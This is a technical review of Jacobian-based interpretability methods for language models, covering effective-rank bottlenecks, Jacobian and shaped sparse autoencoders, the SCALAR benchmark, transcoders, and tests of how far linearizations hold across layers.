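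Fernando and Guitchounts also found a bottleneck when they multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers and measured the product's effective rank, which estimates how many directions carry most of its gain. The effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is each squared singular value's share of the sum of all the squared singular values. For the small MLP, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, which give an effective rank of 1.38, whereas two equal gains would give 2. Llama's last layer alone has an effective rank of 436, but the product over all 32 layers has an effective rank of only 6.7. For OLMo, the product's effective rank fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterwards, so the bottleneck is mostly learned.

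The product's low effective rank also depends on how directions feed into one another within a layer. After a suitable rotation, any square matrix becomes a diagonal of eigenvalues plus a triangular part that passes effects from some directions to others. Removing the triangular part raised the effective rank in Llama from about 7 to 45. Replacing it with random numbers of the same overall size raised the rank to 216, so the triangular part's size can't explain the low rank.

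Fernando and Guitchounts go too far when they conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions survive from start to end, because an effective rank of seven doesn't mean that the other directions have no effect. They also leave the surrounding text out of their Jacobians. They passed each passage's last hidden state through a copy of the layer as if it were the only token, so its attention weight was always 1. In a real text, the weight would be split among positions and would change with the hidden state. The bottleneck may well exist with context too, since a few directions also dominate the detached Jacobian, but the numbers could differ.

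### Whether matched directions line up across layers

Following a concept through several layers is easiest if the directions one layer writes to are also the ones the next layer reads. In Llama, the overlap between one layer's 64 strongest output directions and the next layer's 64 strongest input directions averaged 0.016, the value expected by chance. In trained OLMo it was 0.032. Singular vectors computed separately for each layer therefore don't match up from one layer to the next. The local interaction basis at least gives each layer a single set of features, because it computes the Jacobian from each layer to the features already chosen for the next.

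In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024), Aubry, Meng and colleagues appear to find the opposite. They took the leading singular vectors of one layer's Jacobian, minus the identity, and used them as axes for another layer's Jacobian at the same token. The resulting matrix was close to diagonal in trained models but not in untrained ones. Across more than 30 models, the strength of this effect explained about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores.

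The two findings are compatible. Aubry and colleagues compare one layer's input directions with another's, and do the same for output directions. Two layers that both read direction A and write direction B match by this measure, even though the second layer doesn't read the direction the first one writes. The models and the treatment of context also differ.

These results give some support to the idea of a shared basis. Jacobians at different tokens of a prompt also had similar singular vectors when each described a token's effect on itself. When they described one token's effect on another, the similarity varied, so one set of directions may suit some connections much better than others.

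### Separating live and quiet directions before training an SAE

Singular vectors can also serve a more modest purpose, which is to decide what an SAE should describe. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, take the averaged Jacobian behind the Jacobian lens and split its input directions by gain. For Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 2,304-dimensional hidden states, they call the 1,536 directions with the highest gains "live" and the other 768 "quiet". They then project each hidden state onto the live directions:

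h_live = VVᵀh

where the columns of V are the live input singular vectors.

The first test of the projection used no SAE, only simple classifiers limited to a few coordinates. On 36 tasks, such as identifying the topic or sentiment of a text, classifiers were more accurate with the projected states than with the originals at both layers tested. The result held with 768, 1,152 or 1,792 live directions. On a broader set of 113 tasks, the projection made little difference at layer 12 and helped slightly at layer 20. These tests compared the projected states only with the originals, so they don't show whether directions chosen by variance would have worked as well.

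The benefit mostly disappeared once they trained SAEs. Their new SAE design, which learns to transform the state before matching it to the dictionary, beat existing SAEs on the 36 tasks, with or without the projection. Adding the projection consistently improved results further in only one of the four main settings.

The table also shows how much of the model's predictive ability remained after the hidden state was replaced. 100% is the unmodified model's loss, and 0% is the loss with the state set to zero. The SAEs use 40 latents per token.

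| Replacement for the hidden state | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE trained on the original state | 98% | 97% |
| Live part, without an SAE | 95% | 92% |
| SAE trained on the live part | 93% | 89% |
| SAE trained on the live part, plus the exact quiet part | 99% | 99% |

Discarding the quiet directions degrades the model's performance more than the SAE's own errors do, so these directions matter to the model. As Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues acknowledge, a direction with a low average gain may still matter in particular contexts, for example if its effects have opposite signs and cancel in the average. Ranking directions by the average of JᵀJ, as the local interaction basis does, would keep directions whose effects cancel in this way.

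## Training sparse autoencoders whose features are sparsely connected

Shaped SAEs use the Jacobian to choose which part of a hidden state an SAE reconstructs. A Jacobian sparse autoencoder (JSAE) is a pair of SAEs, one for an MLP's input and one for its output. Its training objective includes the Jacobian, so that each input feature tends to affect only a few output features. The local interaction basis was designed for the same purpose, but an SAE can have more features than the hidden state has dimensions.

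### What an SAE computes

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a vector x into a longer vector s that is mostly zeros, and a decoder, which turns s back into an approximation of x:

s = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec

Each entry of s is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. Early SAEs kept most activations at zero by adding a penalty to the loss. TopK instead keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2, scores of 5, 3, 0.2 and −1 become 5, 3, 0 and 0. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) proposed this design for language models in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. Because TopK fixes the number of active latents, training only has to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂.

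*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) introduced JSAEs and tested them on Pythia, a family of small open models. For Pythia-410m, each SAE has 65,536 latents, 64 times the size of the hidden state, and k is 32.

### Why ordinary SAEs leave dense connections

Understanding what an MLP computes requires knowing which input latents each output latent depends on. Farnik and colleagues compare this to reading a Python function, which is manageable with five arguments but nearly impossible to reason about with 32,000, even if every argument has a clear meaning.

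Training two SAEs separately does nothing to make the connections between their features sparse, because each SAE only has to reconstruct its own vectors. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (Drori, 2025) describes how each feature usually responds slightly to many earlier ones, and how these weak connections can add up to a large effect.

The small MLP from the discussion of singular vectors, in which each unit of x₁ adds (3, 4) to the output and each unit of x₂ adds (0, 5), shows how this can happen. Suppose the input latents are x₁ and x₂, both positive, and the output SAE has two latents:

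| Directions of the output latents | Slopes with respect to x₁ | Slopes with respect to x₂ | Sum of absolute slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3, 4 | 0, 5 | 12 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 10 |

With k = 2, both pairs of directions reconstruct every output perfectly, so reconstruction error doesn't favour either pair. But in the first pair x₁ affects both output latents, whereas in the second each input affects only one. The second pair has the smaller sum, so a penalty on the sum would favour it.

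### Adding the Jacobian to the loss

Farnik and colleagues first write the MLP as a function from input latents to output latents:

f_s(s_x) = e_y(f(d_x(TopK(s_x))))

Here d_x is the decoder of the input SAE, f is the MLP and e_y is the encoder of the output SAE, including its own TopK. The inner TopK leaves s_x unchanged, since s_x has only k nonzero entries, but it makes the derivative with respect to every inactive latent zero. Without it, the Jacobian would include the effect of switching on a 33rd latent, which the input SAE's encoder can never do.

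With J as the Jacobian of f_s, the loss for one token is

MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

MSE is the mean squared error, y is the MLP's output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is zero, this trains two ordinary SAEs. The penalty uses absolute values because they push small entries towards zero as hard as large ones, whereas squares would barely affect small entries. In *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, a February 2025 blog post announcing the method, Farnik mentions trying about a dozen penalties. One called SCAD did slightly better, but the team kept absolute values for simplicity.

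During training, the team first fed the MLP x̂, the input SAE's reconstruction. This made training unstable, because every change to the input SAE also changed the data for the output SAE. At the start, when the reconstructions were meaningless, the output SAE had nothing useful to learn from. They therefore switched to the true activation x, which also means that both SAEs learn from vectors the model produces. This creates a slight mismatch, because f_s starts from latents and so passes x̂ through the MLP. Its output latents match those seen in training only to the extent that x̂ is close to x.

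### The k × k formula

With 32,000 latents on each side and a batch of 1,000 tokens, the full Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. However, only entries between active latents can be nonzero, and each token has k active latents on each side. That leaves k² entries per token, or 1,024 when k is 32.

The formula for these entries follows from the chain rule. Let C be the k columns of the input decoder that belong to active latents, and E the k rows of the output encoder that belong to active latents. A small change in the active input latents then goes through three steps:

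1. The decoder multiplies it by C.
2. The MLP multiplies the result by its own Jacobian, W₂DW₁, where D holds the current slopes of the inner neurons.
3. The encoder multiplies by E. The output TopK has no further effect, as long as the same latents stay active.

The biases drop out because they are constants, which leaves

J = (EW₂) D (W₁C)

Computing this takes three matrix multiplications, since multiplying by D only rescales rows. Automatic differentiation would need k backward passes.

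As an example, take k = 2 and an MLP with two inner neurons. Let EW₂ have rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 2), let the slopes be 0.9 and 0.02, and let W₁C have rows (1, 0.2) and (0, 1). Multiplying the columns of EW₂ by the slopes gives rows (0.9, 0) and (0.45, 0.04). Multiplying this by W₁C gives

J = rows (0.9, 0.18) and (0.45, 0.13).

The entry 0.13 is the effect of the second input latent on the second output latent. Of this, 0.09 goes through the first neuron and 0.04 through the second, which is almost switched off. In another text, the second neuron might be fully on, with a slope of 1. The same entry would then be 0.09 + 2 = 2.09, making the weakest connection the strongest although no weight has changed. The other three entries would stay the same. The average absolute entry, which the penalty measures, would rise from 0.415 to 0.905.

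A connection in a JSAE is specific to a context, and in practice its value varies considerably between tokens. On layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the absolute value of a connection averaged 0.0019 across pairs of latents, and the standard deviation of a single pair's connection across tokens averaged 0.0009.

### Results on Pythia models

JSAEs have far fewer large Jacobian entries than ordinary SAEs on the same model. Part of this difference could be trivial, because shrinking every entry by the same factor would also lower the penalty. To check, Farnik and colleagues compared different norms of the Jacobian. As they increased the penalty's weight, norms that depend on all entries fell, but norms that depend mostly on the largest entries stayed about the same. So the Jacobian shrinks somewhat, but mostly a few entries stay large while the others approach zero.

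How much reconstruction quality declines depends on λ. For small values, the JSAE behaves like a pair of ordinary SAEs. The best compromise was about 0.5 for Pythia-410m and 1 for Pythia-70m, where the Jacobian was much sparser and the model's predictions from the reconstructed activations were only slightly worse. Above 1, every measure of quality declined. Farnik and colleagues don't explain why nearly all of the damage was to the output SAE. One likely reason is that training rescales every decoder column to length 1, so shrinking the input decoder can't reduce the penalty. Shrinking the output encoder can, but it makes the output latents too small to reconstruct y.

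On Pythia-70m, training a pair of JSAEs on 100 million tokens took 72 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and training a single ordinary SAE took 33. Two ordinary SAEs would take about 66 minutes, so the Jacobian penalty adds only around 9% to the training time.

To test whether the latents are still interpretable, the team used a language model to write an explanation of each latent from the texts that activate it most. A language model then judged from the explanation whether highlighted tokens in other texts would activate the latent. JSAEs and ordinary SAEs got very similar scores. These scores evaluate each latent separately, so they don't measure the connections between latents, which JSAEs are meant to make sparse.

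The evidence on what connections represent is limited. In one of the strongest connections in Pythia-410m, both latents respond to the first part of a negative contraction, such as "didn" or "couldn" just before "'t". In one example, the input latent had an activation of 19.4 and the slope was 0.40. Their product, 7.7, is more than enough to account for the output latent's activation of 6.2. The connection is clear, but the MLP seems to be passing on an existing concept instead of turning one concept into another. Farnik and colleagues found the strongest pairs generally interpretable, though they consider interpreting them properly a subtle and unsolved problem. Most pairs also provide few examples to study. Among all pairs that were ever active together in 10,000 documents, half were active together on six tokens or fewer.

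### The control with random weights

Heap and colleagues had found that ordinary SAEs get about the same interpretability scores on a transformer with random weights as on a trained one. This is worrying because a random network has learned nothing. Farnik and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment on Pythia models with re-initialized weights. With either kind of SAE, the trained models had much sparser Jacobians than the re-initialized ones, and switching from ordinary SAEs to JSAEs made a much larger difference on the trained models. They conclude that sparse connections reflect structure that a model learns in training.

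A commenter on Farnik's post objected that the comparison counts entries above fixed thresholds. If training only multiplied the MLP's output by a small constant, fewer entries would pass the thresholds and the Jacobian would look sparser. The check with different norms doesn't rule this out, because it compared different penalties on a trained model, not trained models with random ones. Farnik agreed that more data on this comparison would be good and suggested dividing by a norm that depends on the largest entries. Until someone does this, the control is suggestive but not conclusive.

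### How linear the connections are

A zero entry in the Jacobian means only that a small change in the input latent has no effect on the output latent. A large change might still have an effect, and the Jacobian would not show that connection. To see how often this happens, Farnik and colleagues took the latents active on a token, varied one input latent from 0 to at least 5 while holding the others fixed, and recorded one output latent. The median activation was 2.5. Of 10,000 functions measured this way, 88% were linear and 10% were zero up to a threshold and linear above it. The remaining 2% had other shapes, most of them close to linear. The thresholds are expected because the output SAE's TopK sets a latent to zero when it falls out of the top 32.

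In a second test, they subtracted 1 from an input latent and compared the change in the output latent with the slope. On layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the two nearly matched in 97.7% of 10 million pairs. On a layer of Pythia-70m, 97.5% matched, and most of the failures were pairs with a slope near zero but a large change in the output. In these pairs, the output latent was usually so close to its threshold that the change to the input switched it off.

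These results support the method, but they support a narrower claim than "the MLP is mostly linear". Most connections are tiny, with an average size of 0.0019, so the typical prediction is that subtracting 1 from an input latent will do almost nothing, which is easy to get right. Results for the strong connections alone would be more informative. Errors also accumulate, because each input latent is paired with 32 active output latents. At an error rate of 2.3%, changing one input latent gives an average of 0.7 wrong predictions. This count leaves out inactive output latents that the change might switch on. Such switching is very common across a whole transformer layer. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that zeroing one latent changed which latents the next SAE selected in 74 to 89% of cases.

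Second, only one latent varies at a time. An active latent is one of 32 that make up the MLP's input, so changing it usually changes each neuron's input only a little. Replacing Miles Davis with Carol Jantsch would change many latents at once, and adding up their predicted effects can give the wrong output even if each prediction is right for its latent alone. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 3) and latents a and b are both 2, so the output is 1. Lowering either one to 1 brings the output to 0, as the slope predicts. If both are lowered to 1, the slopes predict −1, but the output is still 0.

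Third, JSAE training makes the functions more linear. Most functions were linear with ordinary SAEs too, but the share was noticeably higher with JSAEs. This may be partly because the penalty flattens many connections, and a flat function counts as linear. The 88% was therefore measured on the MLP using features trained to give small slopes, and it would be lower with other dictionaries.

### Gated MLPs, normalization and attention

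The first version of the method works on one MLP at a time and only on the older kind of MLP, with a single activation function between two matrices. Most current models use gated MLPs, which compute W₂(σ(Wx) ⊗ Zx). Farnik and colleagues expect the extension to be fairly easy, and for the formula it is. By the product rule,

J = EW₂(D₁W + D₂Z)C

where D₂ contains the gate values σ(Wx), and D₁ contains the gate's slopes multiplied by the entries of Zx. This takes one more matrix multiplication.

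It is less certain that the connections would be as sparse or as linear. Both factors in a gated MLP depend on the input x, so an output latent can respond nonlinearly even when only one input latent changes. A commenter on Farnik's post also cited evidence that transcoders, another SAE-like method for MLPs, work less well on gated MLPs.

Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, extended the formula in another direction, to include the residual connection around the MLP and the normalization before it. If the normalization acts on each number separately, with slopes in a diagonal matrix H, then

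J = E(I + W₂DW₁H)C

Standard layer normalization doesn't act on each number separately, and Fillingham and colleagues considered its Jacobian too large to compute throughout training. They replaced the normalization with a tanh-based function and fine-tuned their model to use it. This may not have been necessary, because the Jacobian of normalization amounts to a projection and a rescaling, and layer normalization's subtraction of the mean adds one more projection. One can apply these directly to the k columns of C without storing the full Jacobian.

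Attention is a harder problem because it mixes token positions. Fillingham and colleagues estimate that the full Jacobian of one attention layer in GPT-2 small would take 2.25 terabytes for a text of 1,024 tokens. Nobody has yet trained a JSAE across a whole transformer layer.

### The SCALAR benchmark

A Jacobian with few large entries is useful only if one can ignore the small ones. The SCALAR benchmark, which Fillingham and colleagues published in November 2025, tests this by removing connections:

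1. Rank all connections between two SAEs by importance. The ranking uses integrated gradients, the same kind of averaged slope as in the tests of the local interaction basis, so it doesn't depend on the slope at a single point.
2. Keep only the n most important connections. To compute an output latent, set every input latent without a remaining connection to it to zero, then run the MLP on the rest.
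3. Measure how far the model's output probabilities move from those of the original model.
4. Repeat for many values of n, plot the results, and take the area under the curve. A smaller area is better, because it means that fewer connections are enough.

They compared JSAEs with ordinary TopK SAEs on a four-layer transformer with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. The area reflects reconstruction errors as well as sparsity. A second version of the score isolates sparsity by comparing the output with that of the same SAEs with all their connections in place. The table gives both, in units of 10,000:

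| Layer | TopK | JSAE | TopK, sparsity only | JSAE, sparsity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 5.55 | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 15.4 | 3.9 | 6.7 |

JSAEs did better only in the two middle layers, even though Fillingham and colleagues chose λ for each layer to give the JSAE its best score. In those layers the connections are sparser, but reconstruction errors cancel part of the benefit. A stronger penalty (a higher λ) makes this worse. In layer 2, the highest λ they tried lowered the sparsity-only score to about 1 but raised the main score to 40.

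Fillingham and colleagues report an overall improvement of 8.54% for JSAEs, but this figure is wrong because it adds up scores in different units. In the published table, scores are in tens of thousands for the first two layers and in hundreds of thousands for the last two. In the same units, the JSAE total is only about 1% lower, well within the margin of error, so JSAEs have no clear overall advantage on this model.

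The same paper proposes Staircase SAEs, which have no Jacobian penalty. The dictionary at each layer contains all the latents from earlier layers plus some new ones, so a feature that passes through the residual stream unchanged can keep the same latent. This works across any part of the model, including attention. Dividing the score by the number of possible connections makes Staircase SAEs look much better than TopK SAEs, because the larger Staircase dictionaries allow more connections. Around an MLP they have twice as many possible connections, and the undivided total is only 3% lower than for TopK. In GPT-2 small, the divided score is 39% better than for TopK but the undivided one is 23% worse. The GPT-2 test did not include JSAEs, so their only results on this benchmark come from the Shakespeare model.

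### Transcoders and fixed connections

A JSAE leaves the MLP unchanged and learns features that make the MLP's Jacobian sparse. A transcoder replaces the MLP with a much wider one that has only a few active neurons on any token and is trained to produce the same outputs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) motivates this with the problem in the worked example above. Connections based on gradients hold only for one input, and averaging them over many inputs loses information that matters for a particular input. Each transcoder latent reads from one fixed direction and writes to another, so the direct connection between latents in two layers has a fixed weight, and only their activations change with the input.

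According to Farnik and colleagues, a transcoder latent indicates that the MLP does something related to a concept, whereas a JSAE shows which few input features an output feature is computed from. They think the two methods can't yet be meaningfully compared numerically. A transcoder may introduce errors by imitating the MLP's outputs while computing them differently, but a JSAE's slopes come from the real MLP. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) found transcoder latents significantly easier to interpret than those of ordinary SAEs. They also added an affine map from input to output alongside the latents, which reduced the reconstruction error without making the latents less interpretable. This suggests that a single linear map can handle part of what an MLP does.

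Drori combines ideas from both methods. He uses transcoders that read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers, and SAEs for the attention outputs. He also learns a mask that sets most of the connections between latents to exactly zero. Two latents are connected either in every text or in none, which is stricter than in a JSAE, where each token can have its own set of strong connections. The method also covers all of Pythia-70m except the attention weights and normalization factors, which come from the original model.

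The results were mixed. Many latents never became active, and reconstruction was poor even with no connections removed, because errors built up from layer to layer. One latent, for capitalized words after "of", still had 169 incoming connections. Most of the strongest came from latents for "of" in different contexts, although a single latent for "of" would have been enough. Sparse connections are therefore hard to achieve if the dictionary splits a concept into many narrow latents.

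Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train each layer's latents to predict the next layer's latents, starting from the last layer and working backwards. They measure connection weights by multiplying one layer's decoder by the next layer's encoder. In GPT-2 small, a latent's five strongest connections carried 50% of its total connection weight, compared with 27% for transcoders and 25% for TopK SAEs. The comparison didn't include JSAEs, and it somewhat favours the new method because that method's decoder already predicts the next layer's state. An ordinary SAE's decoder only rebuilds the current state, so the product leaves out whatever the layer itself computes. The steering results avoid this problem. At the same overall change in the model's output, the new latents shifted sentiment or truthfulness more than any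 of the seven alternatives in 15 of 16 comparisons.

Another approach is to make the model itself sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For several simple tasks, they then isolated small circuits whose neurons often matched natural concepts. The connections are the model's weights, so finding them requires no linearization, but the method requires training a new model and can't directly explain an existing one.

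## Testing how far a linearization can be trusted

The single-latent test by Farnik and colleagues covers only small changes to a hidden state. To find where a Jacobian's predictions fail, one can run the model with increasingly large changes and compare the results with the predictions.

### Relative error over step size

Let s and s′ be the hidden states for two concepts at the same layer, and let d = s′ − s. If F is the part of the model that the Jacobian J approximates, the relative error after moving a fraction t of the way from s to s′ is

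error(t) = ‖F(s + td) − F(s) − tJd‖ / ‖F(s + td) − F(s)‖

This is the length of the true change minus the predicted change, divided by the length of the true change. A perfect prediction scores 0. Predicting no change at all scores 1, so a map that scores above 1 is worse than no map. The test has five steps:

1. Choose pairs of concepts that played no part in computing the map.
2. For each pair, set the hidden state to s + td, with t rising from about 0.001 to 1, and run the rest of the model. Leave the states at all other positions as they were.
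3. Calculate the relative error at each value of t.
4. Repeat this with random directions of the same length as d.
5. Report the worst tenth of the errors as well as the median, because a good median can hide frequent failures.

For a smooth function, the error in the exact Jacobian's prediction shrinks with the square of the step, while the true change shrinks in proportion to the step. Halving a small step therefore roughly halves the relative error. If the relative error instead levels off above zero as the step shrinks, J is not the exact Jacobian at s, which is normal when J is averaged over several prompts. The relative error at tiny steps is then due to averaging, and the difference between it and the relative error at t = 1 comes from curvature.

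The error also mixes mistakes in length with mistakes in direction. If the predicted change is r times as long as the true one, and the cosine between them is c, then

error² = 1 + r² − 2rc

For linear relational embeddings, the true change between two subjects was 2.5 to 4.3 times the predicted one. If the predicted direction were perfect, this difference in size would give a relative error of 0.60 to 0.77, which a slope factor could remove entirely. But if the cosine between the predicted and true changes is only 0.9, no slope factor can bring the error below √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44. The size ratio r and the cosine c are therefore worth reporting separately.

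Random directions are usually an easier test than concept directions. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random step typically moves a neuron's input 1/64 as much as a step of the same length along that neuron's input weights. The random step is less likely to push the neuron across a threshold, so low errors along random directions are by themselves weak evidence that a map works for concepts.

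### A neuron with a threshold

Suppose a neuron computes max(0, x − 0.4), where x is 0 for one concept and 1 for another. Its slope is 0 when x is below 0.4 and 1 when x is above 0.4.

| Change in x | Slope at the start | Predicted change | True change | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 to 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 to 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.6 | 0.67 |

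Small steps from either end do not reveal the failure, because the linear prediction is exact until x reaches the threshold. The error for the full step also depends on the starting point, so the test should run in both directions. When the true change is zero, the relative error is undefined, and one has to report the absolute error.

Averaging the slopes at the two ends gives 0.5, which predicts a change of 0.5 and cuts the error to 0.17. This improvement is partly luck, because if the threshold were at 0.9, the true change would be 0.1 and the same average would give an error of 4. Averaging slopes along the path is safer. With the threshold at 0.4, the slopes at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and their average, 0.6, predicts the change exactly. Integrated gradients is based on this idea. The method requires knowing the end point in advance, and it gives a slope for one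 change rather than a reusable map.

### Latents near the selection cut-off

The TopK rule in an SAE adds a more abrupt threshold, because when a latent enters the top k, its activation jumps from zero to about the lowest activation already selected. Li measured how much this matters on five public pairs of SAEs for small Pythia models, with one SAE before a whole transformer layer and one after it. At 512 positions in ordinary text, Li multiplied the activation of each active latent, one at a time, by 0.9, 0.5 or 0, recomputed the layer, and compared the exact change in the next SAE's activations with the Jacobian's prediction.

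The Jacobian predicts changes in the scores that the next SAE's encoder gives its latents, and there are two ways to turn these into activations. The usual way keeps the latents that were active before the change and adjusts only their activations. Li's alternative adds the predicted change to every latent's score and picks the top k again. The table gives median relative errors for one pair in Pythia-70M. The last column is for SAEs that use ReLU instead of TopK, at the same layers of a closely related model.

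| Activation multiplied by | TopK, original selection | TopK, selecting again | ReLU, original selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.702 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| 0 | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.075 |

The first column rises suddenly because it reports medians, which stay low until the selection changes in more than half of the cases. Multiplying by 0.9 changed the selection in 22% of cases, and multiplying by 0.5 changed it in 65%. Even where the median is 0.017, about a fifth of the cases therefore probably have large errors.

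Selection changes so easily because some inactive latents are close to the cut-off. The median gap between the cut-off and the nearest inactive latent was 0.008 to 0.018, in the units of the hidden state. When zeroing a latent changed the selection, the latents that entered or left accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in activations. Their activations typically moved 6 to 10 times as far as their scores. With ReLU, a latent's activation starts at zero and grows gradually, so latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of it.

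Closeness to the cut-off isn't enough to predict which latents enter. Given the number that would enter, ranking latents by closeness alone identified 43% of them, and ranking by predicted rise in score identified under 3%. Ranking by the sum of the original score and the predicted rise identified 85%.

Li proves that reapplying the selection rule would give the exact activations if the layer were exactly linear along the change. The remaining error, 0.121 when a latent is zeroed, therefore comes from the layer's curvature. On SAEs that Li trained for the study, averaging the slope over five points along the path and then reapplying the rule removed nearly all of the error. For changes to one latent, most of the linearization's error comes from the selection rule, and the layer itself is close to linear.

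This no longer holds for larger changes. When Li zeroed all 16 active latents of the Pythia-70M pair at once, selecting again raised the prediction error from 0.631 to 0.670. Averaging over five points reduced the error to 0.124 or less. Running the layer again gives the exact answer and is often faster. For 48 changes at one position, recomputing took 2.9 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card, while predicting with the Jacobian and selecting again took 10.3.

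More accurate activations also don't guarantee a better prediction of the model's behaviour. Li wrote both sets of predicted activations back into the model on a subject-verb agreement task. The mean error in the model's preference between the two verb forms was 0.146 with the original selection, 0.285 with the new one, and 0.237 when predicting no change. The new selection did worse because the latents that enter or leave represent a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the hidden state. In the real model, the part of the state that the SAE fails to reconstruct also changes and cancels the excess, but the experiment held this part fixed. Many of the jumps are therefore in the SAE's description of the state and not in the state itself. This was one task on one pair of SAEs, but the same problem appeared when Li chained predictions over two layers. Passing through the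 middle SAE's latents gave errors of 0.88 or more, compared with 0.053 for a single Jacobian across both layers.

### How similar Jacobians are across prompts

A map computed on some prompts is useful for others only if the prompts have similar Jacobians. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* relies on this similarity, because it computes each layer's Jacobian once, at an average hidden state, and reuses it for every prompt. To test this, the study sampled 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B and compared their strongest output directions, weighted by gain. The similarity score is 1 if two Jacobians have the same strongest output directions with gains in the same proportions, and 0 if those directions are perpendicular.

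For unrelated prompts, the scores were around 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in the middle layers. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, the scores varied less across layers and were about 0.5 in the middle. Jacobians were less similar between prompts of different kinds, such as computer code and Japanese text, than between prompts of the same kind, but they were still somewhat similar.

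A score of 0.8 does not guarantee that two Jacobians act similarly, because the measure ignores input directions. For example, a Jacobian with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) have a score of 1 because both affect only the first output. But an input step of (1, 0) changes the output by (1, 0) under the first Jacobian and leaves it unchanged under the second. The study also compares the scores only with those of random matrices. All the Jacobians of one layer come from the same weights, so they might be fairly similar even in an untrained model. A more direct test would use one prompt's Jacobian to predict changes on another prompt and report the relative error.

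### How errors build up over layers

An error in one layer passes through all the later ones, which may shrink or amplify it. Suppose each of 20 layers adds an error of 0.1. The total stays below 0.2 if every layer halves the errors it receives, but reaches 5.7 if every layer enlarges them by 10%.

The steering study derives a bound of this kind. Let δᵢ be the gap between the actual hidden state and a reference state at layer i. Then

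‖δₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φₖ,₁‖‖δ₁‖ + Σᵢ ‖Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁‖ (‖εᵢ‖ + ½Lᵢ‖δᵢ‖²)

where the sum runs over the layers before k. The matrix Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁ is the product of the linear maps from layer i + 1 to layer k, so its norm limits how much later layers can amplify an error. The term εᵢ is there because the reference states are averages, and running a layer on one average doesn't give exactly the next. Lᵢ measures the layer's curvature. Because the gap enters the last term squared, doubling it can quadruple the new error that each layer adds.

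In ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B, the gap stayed below the bound at every layer, and tests on other models gave the same result. For jailbreak attempts, and for Japanese prompts with a reference taken from prompts about code, the bound became looser but the gap remained stable.

These results don't show that a product of 20 Jacobians can be trusted. The linear maps in the bound include the steering controller, which keeps errors from growing by pushing the state back towards the reference at every layer. The study also estimated each Lᵢ from the largest curvature seen in sampled runs, so the curvature on a new prompt could exceed the estimate. Thresholds are a particular problem because the required constant can grow without limit, as it does for the neuron above when the starting point approaches 0.4 from below. The published curves also divide the gap by the typical size of the hidden state,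 not by the size of a true change, which makes errors look smaller if hidden states are large.

Predictions without such corrections can still work well for small pushes. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, computed Jacobians for the last token's state, reduced them to 32 dimensions per layer, and chained them together. They used the resulting linear model to predict how strongly a push along a concept direction at each layer would affect a concept score, such as toxicity or sentiment, at the end of the network. Across ten tasks, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects over the layers averaged 0.77 in GPT-2, 0.81 in GPT-2-medium and 0.995 in GPT-2-large. They measured these effects on prompts not used to compute the Jacobians.

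This shows that the Jacobians can identify the best layers for a push. It doesn't show that they predict the size of its effect, because a prediction that is half the true effect at every layer would still have a correlation of 1. Nettasinghe and Joseph also used small pushes, with lengths of at most 0.5, and didn't scale them to the distance between real concepts. They measured each effect by pushing in both directions and taking half the difference, which cancels the quadratic part of the curvature. For eˣ at 0, the slope predicts that a push of 1 will change the output by 1. The actual change is 1.72, but half the difference between pushes of 1 and −1 is only 1.18. Replacing a concept is a push in one direction, so a test should measure the effect of a one-way push. They also didn't try random directions, so it is unclear whether concept directions are harder to predict.

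### The copy in the residual stream

A layer adds its update g(h) to its input, so the relative error of the whole output can be small even if the linear map's estimate of the update is completely wrong.

Suppose a layer copies x to its first output and writes 0.2 times the threshold neuron's activation to its second. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output changes by (1, 0.12), but the Jacobian at 0 predicts (1, 0). The relative error is 0.12 / 1.007, or about 12%. It is this small only because the copied x makes up most of the change. The layer computes only the 0.12, and the Jacobian misses all of it, so the relative error for the update alone is 100%.

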